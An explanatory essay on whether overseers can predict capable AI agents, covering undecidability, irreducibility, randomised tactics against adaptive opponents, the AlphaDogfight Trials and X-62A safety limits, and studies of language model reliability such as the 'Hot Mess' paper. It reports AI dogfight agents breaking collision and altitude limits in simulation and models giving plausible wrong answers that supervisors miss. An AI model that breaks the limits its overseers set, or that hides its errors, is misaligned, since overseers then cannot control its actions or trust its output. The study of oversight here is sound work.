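Melo and colleagues describe one restriction that is already common. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. Questions about its behavior are therefore decidable in principle by testing every possible input, but an input of just 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has around 10⁹⁰ possible values, which is far too many to try. Putting the network in a loop to make an agent removes even the guarantee that it will stop. The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*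 proposes restoring that guarantee by limiting the number of steps. It adds that this limit does not align the agent with what people want, but only makes it possible in principle to check whether the agent is aligned.

### Irreducible detail and predictable outlines

Even when a program is certain to stop, there may be no faster way to learn its result than to run it. The number-scrambling program is an example, because its rule allows no shortcut. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, called such processes computationally irreducible. If the amateur's chess program were irreducible, he would have no faster way to predict its moves than to run the copy.

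Israeli and Goldenfeld reply in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that people rarely need every detail. They studied cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules.

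They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, summarised each block by a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that would predict the summaries. The requirement is

C(f^(T·t)(a)) = g^t(C(a))

Here, a is the starting row, f is the original rule, g is the new rule, C is the summary, and T is the number of original steps per new step. Running the original rule for T·t steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule for t steps. The forecaster can then skip the detail.

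Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and gave a block the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The block values then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. One can therefore easily predict, without knowing the values of the cells elsewhere, that solid stretches of 1s will shrink from their edges.

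Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries of some kind for 240 of the 256 rules. The result is weaker than that number suggests, because a summary can itself follow a complicated rule, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, they knew of such a proof only for rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Rule 110's simple summary depends on the pattern 01010 never appearing after the start. They call this prediction trivial, but it would be useful to an overseer if 01010 stood for an accident.

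Physicists rely on the same idea when they describe gases. *Prediction* (2010) explains that the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the approximate behaviour of the whole can still be predictable. It adds that the difficulty is finding the right level of description. The chess program is certain to make only legal moves, but knowing this doesn't help an overseer predict whether it will win.

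*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* argues from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that sufficiently powerful AI will show undecidable and irreducible behaviour. But the cellular automaton Rule 110 can carry out any computation and still has a feature that anyone can predict at every future step. So even if some of an agent's behaviour is irreducible, the part that matters to its overseer may be predictable.

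### Whether alignment becomes harder too

Some writers argue from the unpredictability of capable agents that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue what people want, becomes harder as the systems grow more intelligent. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* begins with a new version of Yampolskiy's proof, which holds that more intelligent agents act on better models of their environment. A less intelligent agent has a worse model, so it cannot reproduce the better one and cannot predict the actions that follow from it.

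One objection in the essay is that the weaker agent might compensate with speed. The essay's reply is that training also pushes intelligent agents towards speed and simplicity, and that artificial neural networks already run much faster than human thought. This is a good answer if the forecaster is an unaided person, but it does not apply to someone with a copy of the agent, who may know very little about chess or the world and still have a perfect model of the agent.

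The essay then argues that aligning an agent requires predicting either its actions or its goal, and that its goal is also hard to predict because the value it places on an action depends on its model of the world. The essay acknowledges that good approximations might be possible. Its more persuasive argument is that the overseer of a more capable agent must know the agent's goal more precisely. If that goal differs slightly from what people want, a more capable agent will pursue the difference further and may do more harm. This is a reason to expect alignment to become harder as capability increases, but it concerns errors in the goal and would hold even if the overseer could foresee every action.

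Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from self-prediction instead. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide until it has deliberated. If a simple method could predict whether the system's behaviour would be safe, the system could apply the method to itself and learn the result of its deliberation before deliberating. They conclude that no such method can exist.

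This argument fails when the prediction concerns only a property of the decision. A chess program that can output only legal moves could predict with certainty, before it starts to calculate, that it will choose a legal move, but it would still have to calculate which one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that their argument doesn't apply to predictions that are merely probable, since people often make those about themselves. They also allow that it might not apply to a predictor more complex than the agent, but they worry that such a predictor could be intelligent enough to need overseeing too. An overseer who runs a copy of a dangerous agent faces this problem immediately. He must isolate the copy, which then doesn't receive the replies that the real agent will get from the world.

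### What exact foresight costs

The halting problem assumes unlimited time, which no real overseer or agent has. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers agents that must answer yes or no within a fixed number of steps, with silence counting as no. A forecaster can always compute their decisions by running the agent until the deadline. But Lloyd shows that any general method for predicting them must sometimes take more steps than the decision itself. If a method were always quicker, somebody could build an agent that used it to predict its own answer and then gave the opposite one before the deadline.

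*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that a forecaster needs only a little more computing power than the agent, provided she doesn't tell the agent her forecast, since it might then do something else. Lloyd's limit applies to the number of steps, not the time they take, so a forecaster with a faster computer can have the answer first. The limit also allows shortcuts for particular agents. For example, if a program calculates for a trillion steps and then answers yes whatever the result, anyone who has read its last line can predict the answer immediately.

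Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that a program that can learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s up to a given complexity must be roughly that complex itself. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor here is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence or makes the predictions. Predicting one particular sequence requires a program only slightly longer than the one that generates it, because the predictor can run the generator. Some very complex sequences are also easy to predict, such as a long random string followed by zeros forever.

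Shortcuts for predicting an agent are less likely to exist if the agent is both competent and efficient. If somebody could name every move of the amateur's chess program with less work than the program does, he could play those moves and have an equally strong but more efficient program. Exact forecasts therefore take at least as much work as the most efficient way of producing the same decisions, although they may take less work than the agent does if the agent is wasteful. Only this part of Yampolskiy's proof still holds once the forecaster may use a computer. An overseer can predict some of a stronger agent's steps, and perhaps many properties of its results, with little work, but predicting all its decisions exactly takes about as much time, computation or both as matching its competence.

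## Adaptive opponents and the commander's dilemma

The commander's enemy also watches her aircraft and moves his defences based on what he expects it to do. He is an adaptive opponent, one who observes an agent's behaviour and changes his own to exploit it. The commander's dilemma is that whatever makes the aircraft hard for the enemy to predict may also make it hard for her.

How serious this is depends on why the aircraft is hard to predict. It may randomise, as a footballer does when he picks a corner for a penalty kick at random. It may search further than the people watching it, as Deep Blue did, and find good moves that they miss. Or it may keep learning, so that its policy today differs from the one they studied last week. One agent can do all three, but each has a different effect on how much the overseer can know that the enemy can't.

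### Two routes to one target

Suppose the aircraft can attack a target from the north or the south, and the enemy has enough missiles to guard only one route. The aircraft's chance of success depends on both choices:

| | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flies north | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Aircraft flies south | 0.8 | 0 |

If the aircraft always flies north, the enemy will notice and guard the north, and the aircraft will succeed one time in five. If it always flies south, the enemy will guard the south and the aircraft will never succeed. A fixed choice therefore guarantees a success rate of at most 0.2.

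Now suppose the aircraft tosses a fair coin before each attack. If the enemy guards the north, the aircraft's chance of success is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.8, which is 0.5. If he guards the south, it is half of 1.0 plus half of 0, which is also 0.5. Even if the enemy knows that the aircraft decides by tossing a coin, he can't push its chance below 0.5 unless he also knows how the coin landed.

No other policy guarantees more. Let p be the probability that the aircraft flies north and q the probability that the enemy guards the north. The chance of success is then

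E(p, q) = p + 0.8q − 1.6pq

When p is 1/2, the terms containing q cancel and the chance is 0.5 whatever the enemy does. When q is 5/8, the terms containing p cancel, so an enemy who guards the north with probability 5/8 keeps the aircraft's chance at 0.5 whatever the aircraft does.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this type has such a balance. His minimax theorem applies when two sides each have a finite number of options, can randomise among them, and have exactly opposed interests. It states that

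max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q)

The left side is the most the attacker can guarantee if he has to reveal his probabilities first. The right side is the lowest result the defender can hold him to if the defender has to reveal probabilities first instead. Because the two are equal, a side that randomises in the right proportions loses nothing when its opponent learns them. The commander can therefore be sure of the expected result, 0.5, even though neither she nor the enemy knows the route.

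### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee concerns the average over many attacks. With a fresh toss for each of 100 attacks, there is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 will succeed, however the enemy moves his missiles. The outcome of a single attack, though, is as uncertain as the route, and each carries one bit of surprise. On average, all four attacks will fail in one of every sixteen series of four. The amateur watching Deep Blue could be nearly certain that it would win the game in front of him, but the commander can't be nearly certain that any particular attack will succeed.

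The figures in the table also have to be right. Suppose bad weather has cut the chance of success on an unguarded southern route from 0.8 to 0.4, and nobody has told the commander. If he tosses a coin to choose the route and the enemy always guards the north, the aircraft's chance of success is only 0.3. If the enemy acquires enough missiles to guard both routes, it falls to 0.1. If the table is right, the coin toss yields 0.5 whichever route the enemy guards, so the guarantee holds even if he plays badly or doesn't want to stop the aircraft.

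Finally, the coin toss has to stay secret. Suppose the enemy guesses the route correctly with probability a, whichever route the aircraft takes, and guards the route he guesses. The aircraft's chance of success is then 0.9 − 0.8a. It falls from 0.5 when he guesses at random to 0.3 when he is right three times in four. If the tosses leak completely, he is always right and the chance is 0.1, which is lower than if the aircraft openly flew north every time.

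Being predictable does no harm, however, when one option is best whatever the opponent does. If the aircraft flew so low that its chance in the north was 0.9 even against the missiles, it should always fly north, and the commander could publish the route in advance. She faces a dilemma only when the enemy can benefit from predicting her choice.

### Informing the overseer but not the enemy

Randomisation is the easiest case for the commander. If she has a copy of the software and the seed for its random numbers, she can work out tonight's route hours before take-off. An enemy who has watched a hundred flights still has only an even chance of guessing the route, provided nobody can feasibly predict the numbers without the seed.

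She also has to avoid revealing the route through her own actions. If she moves a rescue helicopter north before every northern flight, the enemy can watch the helicopter. She can't freely cancel flights based on their route either. If she dislikes the southern route and cancels every southern flight, the remaining flights will all go north, and an enemy who notices will cut their chance of success to 0.2. An overseer who can foresee and veto the agent's random choices may make the agent predictable again.

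Superior search is much harder to share with only one side. The commander and her enemy can see the same aircraft positions, and neither can work out what a better tactician would do next. A private copy of the agent gives her little warning, because it also has to wait for the enemy's latest move. The aircraft could also send her each intended action over an encrypted link, but she wouldn't know why the action was a good one, and in a dogfight she would have a fraction of a second to consider it.

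A simple rule that let the commander predict the aircraft's manoeuvres in her head would serve her better. But such a rule would connect what the aircraft observes with what it does, and an enemy who saw enough flights could probably work it out. If he has an equally capable agent, he may predict her aircraft better than she can. Secrecy can delay him, but it can't improve her own ability to predict the aircraft.

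Learning can put the overseer at a disadvantage too. Suppose the aircraft estimates from past attacks how often the enemy guards each route. If he has guarded the north every night for two weeks, it flies south, where its chance of success is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it chose by coin flip. But the enemy created that record and knows what it contains. He can guard the north for two weeks, then move his missiles south on the night that matters, and the aircraft will fly into them. A commander who has not kept up with the data would be more surprised by the southern flight than the enemy would be.

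She can prevent this by freezing the policy, so that the aircraft flies only the version she has tested. Or she can let the policy learn between missions and review each new version before it flies. The enemy can study a frozen policy for weaknesses, and people have found exploits against superhuman Go programs by studying fixed versions of them. Reviewing each new version takes time, and the enemy may change his tactics again in the meantime. Even a frozen policy can surprise her in a situation that her tests did not include, and an adaptive opponent looks for such situations.

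### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0 in simulated dogfights, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had invited eight teams to build agents for close-range air combat, and the winning agent faced the pilot. Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes how a small company, Heron Systems, built the winner, Falco, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Over about five weeks, Falco fought billions of dogfights against a league of 102 agents. It had no explicit model of how either aircraft would move, so it did most of its search for good moves in training rather than during the fight.

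Falco turned towards its enemy at once, flew straight at him while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots' training rules prohibit this by keeping aircraft at least 500 feet apart and restricting head-on gunshots, so pilots can imagine the tactic, although the Center for Public Integrity calls it "unimaginable for human pilots". The rules prevent accidents in training. In combat, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the debris.

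The simulation included no such rules, and DARPA's programme manager told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke them. Anyone who had expected Falco to fly like a trained pilot would therefore have been wrong, but this had little to do with its skill, because the specification left out a limit that human pilots had learned to observe. Banger thought those habits put him at a disadvantage, because the agent could exploit his reluctance to take positions that risked a collision.

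The contest also shows that an agent can win even when its opponent can predict its general plan. Banger had watched Falco's earlier fights and came prepared to evade its head-on attacks, yet he never fired a shot. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) attribute Falco's victory to quick kills and highly accurate shooting. Banger predicted Falco's plan well but had no effective reply, much as a missile crew would gain little from knowing the route of an aircraft it could rarely hit.

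Banger could adapt between fights, although the organisers did not allow the agents to learn during the trials. After four defeats he said that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working" (The Next Web, 2020). In the fifth fight he turned sharply out of the plane of the attack and drew Falco down towards the minimum permitted altitude. Heron's agents had broken the altitude limit in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but Heron had since trained Falco to avoid this. Banger survived longer but lost again. One changed tactic in one fight is a weak test of how an agent that cannot learn would perform against an opponent who studies it for months.

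The simulation also favoured Falco. It gave Falco the exact state of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic, and it modelled the gun as a one-degree cone 3,000 feet long, so an agent could do damage simply by pointing accurately.

### From simulation to real aircraft

DARPA and the US Air Force next put AI agents into the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16. In December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the agents flew it against simulated opponents while staying within real airspace boundaries. In September 2023 they flew it against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Defense News (2024) reported that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Officials declined to say how often the AI won.

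In simulation, the agents had not learned to follow training rules or avoid overloading the airframe. The developers added structural limits before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The X-62A also carried safety pilots, who could disengage the AI independently of its software. With these safeguards, the airmen could load an unfamiliar agent without predicting its tactics. An official told AFRL that the design of the aircraft's safety trip system let the team revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

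The safety pilots never had to take over in 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. DARPA also says that the AI broke none of the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. If each flight had carried an independent 13 per cent chance of a takeover, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software along the way, as Kohler (2024) records in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, so a clean record with one version of the software is only indirect evidence about the next.

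In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter. The fights took place beyond visual range, with a safety pilot on board (Helsing, 2025). Breaking Defense reported that Centaur faced a real Gripen D in the third flight and that, during the tests, it cued the human pilot when to fire missiles. The aircraft's design keeps safety-critical flight software separate from mission software. According to Army Recognition, this let engineers install and change Centaur without affecting the certification of the flight-critical systems.

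The X-62A returned to testing in April 2026 with two programmes that the Air Force announced in August. In one of them, HAVE HEAT, an AI agent used live infrared data to steer the aircraft into 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The target was a real T-38 jet. Neither DefenseScoop nor The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the T-38 tried to adapt to the agent's tactics. The intercepts are therefore weaker evidence that an agent can beat a resourceful opponent than they are that it can use real sensors.

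The parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, bears more directly on the commander's problem. It tested enhanced safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from violating limits their users set, and put an outside developer's agent on the X-62A. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force used this agent to evaluate the rules, while the Air Force Test Center lists the agent and the rules as separate parts of the test. If the rules did constrain an agent the Air Force had not built, that would be evidence that an overseer can enforce limits without knowing an agent's tactics.

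A runtime safety filter can enforce limits of this kind by checking commands during flight. The commander can then forecast that her aircraft will stay above a certain altitude, even if she can't forecast its next turn. How much a limit reduces the chance of success depends on what it excludes. An order to return before dawn might leave both routes to the target open, and the coin toss would still guarantee a 0.5 chance of success. An order never to fly over a village in the north would leave only the southern route, and once the enemy learned of the order, the aircraft would never succeed. The order may still be right, but the commander should know that she is giving up the mission as well as the northern route.

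### How predictable a weapon should be

Campaigners against autonomous weapons regard their unpredictability as a reason not to build them. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, says they are "unpredictable by design" because their makers program them to stay a step ahead of enemy systems. The page is right that combat rewards agents whose behaviour an enemy can't anticipate. But if the unpredictability comes from randomisation, the commander can hold the seed and may be able to predict behaviour that the enemy can't. The page's stronger argument is that machine-learning algorithms interact with a changing battlefield in ways that are extremely difficult to predict. That difficulty affects the commander too, and holding the seed doesn't remove it.

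The autonomous weapons that existed in 2019 were not typically designed to confuse the enemy either. Most used simple, rule-based software to select and attack targets, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC nonetheless considers such weapons unpredictable, because it distinguishes knowing how a weapon works from knowing what will happen when it is used. A landmine that always explodes under a certain weight works in an entirely predictable way, but whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when.

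The ICRC argues that limits on a weapon's task, environment, area and period of operation can make the consequences of using it more predictable. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks any ship with a certain radar signature, and civilian ships with a similar signature enter its patrol area at random, on average once every ten hours. A ten-hour patrol has about a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one, and a half-hour patrol about 5 per cent. The commander can therefore reduce the danger by shortening the patrol, without learning anything more about how the weapon chooses its targets. But she has to know how often civilian ships pass. An enemy who understands the limits may also wait until the patrol ends or send his own ships among the civilian ones.

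The ICRC doesn't claim that limits remove all unpredictability, and it doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war except in the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments. It also has little faith that a human supervisor would solve the problem. She needs to understand the situation and have the time and means to intervene. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators could deactivate the systems. She also has to know how the weapon will behave so that she can judge when she will need to intervene, and the ICRC says this requires a predictable environment. An adaptive opponent will make the environment as unpredictable as he can.

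In a study of military AI for the UN institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel treats predictability as a matter of degree and asks what level is appropriate for a weapon in a given instance of use, and how anyone could assure it. The appropriate level can vary by place. A commander might accept unforeseen manoeuvres from an aircraft over empty sea but refuse to let the same aircraft fly over a city. Commanders already give subordinates some freedom in how to achieve a stated purpose, a practice called mission command, but that freedom also depends on what the subordinates could damage.

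An agent can surprise its overseer without making an error, according to the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines the predictability problem to include correct outcomes that nobody could foresee at deployment, some of which may be unwanted. Tests for malfunctions would not flag an aircraft that always turns back at the first sign of the enemy, because it would be working as specified.

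Taddeo and colleagues propose assessing people and AI systems together as teams and adapting a principle from safety engineering, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers who follow it keep reducing a risk until reducing it further would take far more money or effort than it was worth. Taddeo and colleagues hold that the acceptable risk should be lower when an AI system supports decisions with greater impact, and they warn that the principle would not be enough by itself. In the example of the two routes, a commander following the principle would weigh the value of knowing the route in advance against any lower chance of success. If she can't learn the result of the coin toss without the enemy learning it too, she can still know the route by ordering the aircraft to fly north every time, but its guaranteed chance of success will fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

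## What experiments show about foreseeing capable systems

### Variation and ignorance

Suppose the commander has two aircraft. Before each attack, one chooses the northern or southern route at random, with equal probability. The other always flies north, but she doesn't know this and considers both routes equally likely. Either aircraft's next route will surprise her by one bit, the first because it is random and the second because she doesn't know that the aircraft always flies north.

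A forecaster's average surprise is the sum of these two parts. If a system takes action x with probability p(x), and the forecaster gives that action the probability q(x), then

average surprise = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The first sum is the aleatoric part, which comes from the system's variation from run to run. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how far the forecaster's beliefs are from the system's real tendencies. For the aircraft that tosses a coin, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. The values are reversed for the other aircraft.

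Experiments on AI systems often don't separate how much a model's behavior varies from how well people understand it. Researchers can measure the variation by running a model many times on the same question. If they instead ask people where a model will succeed, the answers depend on both, and researchers can't tell from the results alone whether the model is erratic or people misunderstand it. The claim that capable systems are harder to predict could be true because those systems are more erratic or because people understand them less well.

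### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game completely surprised Lee and the commentators (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. The move therefore carried about 13.3 bits of surprise for anyone who expected AlphaGo to play like a person.

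But one in 10,000 was not the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, because the program also searched ahead from the position and found that the move was good. Somebody with a copy of AlphaGo and enough computing power might well have predicted it, so much of the surprise probably came from the spectators' ignorance. It is also a single move, famous because it surprised people, so we can't infer from it how often AlphaGo's other moves were surprising.

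### Teaching grandmasters to see what AlphaZero sees

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Schut and colleagues tested whether strong human players could learn ideas that AlphaZero had discovered but they had not.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that accompanied its plans. They kept a pattern only if it both helped another program play better and contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They called each remaining pattern a concept and turned positions in which it mattered into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

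Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

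The number of puzzles was small. Three players had 12 in each round and the fourth had 16, so the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The fourth player solved one more puzzle after the lesson than before.

A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. The study therefore comes close to testing step-level prediction, although the players were looking for the best move rather than guessing AlphaZero's. AlphaZero didn't change between the rounds, so any real improvement came from the players knowing more. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the last round, and all four players received the lesson, so there is no untaught group to compare them with. However, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as a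 failure.

Schut and colleagues selected concepts that human games lacked, so the first-round scores don't mean that grandmasters can foresee only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan included pushing a pawn that sheltered its own king. The grandmaster missed the plan and called the pawn push "not natural", but after seeing the calculations could explain why it was strong. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another concept, which involved playing for space instead of winning back lost material, a player found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed it in the last.

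The grandmasters could often judge AlphaZero's plans in such positions after seeing them, so it is cognitively uncontainable there only in the ordinary sense. This is encouraging for an overseer who reviews plans, though she would need expertise comparable to a grandmaster's and access to the agent's calculations. Even after the lesson, the players missed more than half of the moves. The study used only one program, so it can't show whether a stronger one would be harder to learn from.

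### Where people expect language models to succeed

People often decide whether to trust a language model with a question based on how it handled a few others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of people making such inferences across 79 tasks. The inferences followed consistent patterns that a statistical model could predict, but they poorly matched how the language models actually performed. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

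A more capable model can be worse to use even if it gets more questions right overall. Suppose people have 100 questions and trust an older model with only 40 of them, of which it gets 38 right and 2 wrong. A newer model has impressed them with some difficult answers, so they trust it with 90, of which it gets 78 right and 12 wrong. If a correct answer adds one point and a mistake subtracts one, the newer model is better to use, with 66 points to the older model's 36. If a mistake subtracts ten points, the older model is better, with 18 points to the newer model's −42.

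*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024) examined which questions language models get wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. They scored each question by how difficult people would expect it to be, and asked it in 15 wordings.

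Larger models that were also trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. All the models did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, so people's expectations had some predictive value. But the models also failed on questions that people found very easy, and users could not rely on the larger ones across any range of easy questions. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on easy science questions, though it generally improved on its predecessor mostly at medium and high difficulty. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and human supervisors frequently overlooked such errors on difficult questions.

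"Less reliable" in the title of Zhou and colleagues' paper therefore means that users could not anticipate the models' errors, not that the models succeeded less often. The larger, instruction-trained models also gave more stable results when the wording of a question changed. These results support a trade-off between capability and predictability only for forecasters who rely on their own sense of what is difficult.

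The models in both studies are now old. Two later papers tested newer models on related points, though neither repeated the original experiments. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from existing tests and checked every remaining error by hand. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test of simple tasks. However, on most of the original tests, the majority of apparent errors came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions, so a surprising failure on an easy question may be a fault in the test.

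The other paper, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score for consistency when an instruction is slightly changed. On instructions about the number of words to write, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 96 per cent on the ordinary measure and 88 per cent on the stricter one. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83.1 and 40 per cent. The stronger model was also more consistent, the opposite of a trade-off between capability and predictability, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

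### Whether a model repeats its errors

A model that gets a question wrong may give the same wrong answer on every run or a different answer each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme of the AI company Anthropic, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how the balance between these two kinds of error changes with a model's size and the length of its reasoning. They wanted to know whether very capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

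Their measure starts from a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely the answers from individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, across a set of questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes on every run, and a value of 1 means its average answers are correct and all its error comes from variation between runs.

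For multiple-choice questions, each run produces a set of probabilities for the possible answers. The formula then becomes

error = D(y‖f̄) + E[ D(f̄‖f) ]

Here y is the distribution with all the probability on the correct answer, f is the result of one run, and f̄ is an average over the runs. D is the same kind of distance as the second sum in the formula for average surprise. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues also found similar patterns when they used squared differences instead of D.

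The researchers ran each question at least 30 times with different random seeds. On the two main multiple-choice tests they also varied the worked examples shown before the question, so part of the variance there came from changes in the input. The models, all from 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 in several sizes. The tests covered graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and attitudes relevant to safety, such as a wish to survive.

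The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as those with less, but variance made up a larger share of the longer runs' error.

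Model size had a mixed effect on the share of error due to variance. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty on MMLU. As the models grew, the share due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it tended to stay the same or rise, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the share due to variance increased.

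### A growing share of a shrinking error

A larger share of variance can accompany a large improvement. Suppose a small model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in one run out of ten, and a large model in nine out of ten. With squared differences, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the figures are:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.09 |
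| Total error | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share due to variance | 10% | 90% |

The large model makes a ninth as many mistakes as the small one, and its error-incoherence is nine times as high, but the two models have the same variance. A forecaster who knows both success rates can predict the two models' next answers equally well, with an average surprise of 0.47 bits. So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't by itself mean that a model has become harder to predict.

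Error-incoherence indicates whether another attempt is likely to help. On yes-or-no questions, it equals the chance that a model which has just made a mistake would get the same question right on a fresh run. Averaging ten runs would reduce the large model's error in the table from 0.10 to about 0.02, but the small model's only from 0.90 to 0.82. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect by sampling 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. Averaging more answers reduced the variance in proportion and left the bias unchanged. They also point out that an agent acting in the world often can't return to the starting point and try again.

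Critics objected mainly to the paper's conclusions about future AI. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blogger called RobertM argues that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the everyday meaning of the word. A model with almost no error could score as highly incoherent if variance caused most of the error that remained, and it could still competently pursue a harmful goal. The numbers in the table support this point. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with model size. The paper also tested Google's Gemma 3 models, whose error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

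A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted some of this. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. A later version of the paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects to the comparison between runs of the same question on the grounds that a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The greater scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models. This matters for extrapolating to future systems, but less to an overseer today, who can treat unusually long reasoning as a warning that another run might give a different answer, whatever the cause. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct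 failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies, so the overseer would still have to find out what went wrong.

The experiments also measured results rather than steps. In the software tests, two runs that passed the same unit tests counted as identical even if the agent had edited different files in a different order. An agent could show no variance on this measure even if its overseer predicted none of its actions.

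### Forecasting success one question at a time

A statistical forecaster may predict a language model's performance better than people's own sense of difficulty does. Zhou and colleagues published ADeLe, the method based on ability profiles, in *Nature* in April 2026. It rates every question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and adds a number for how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o assigns the ratings using written rules, and they agreed well with those of five people. A simple statistical model then learns how the ratings relate to a particular language model's successes and failures.

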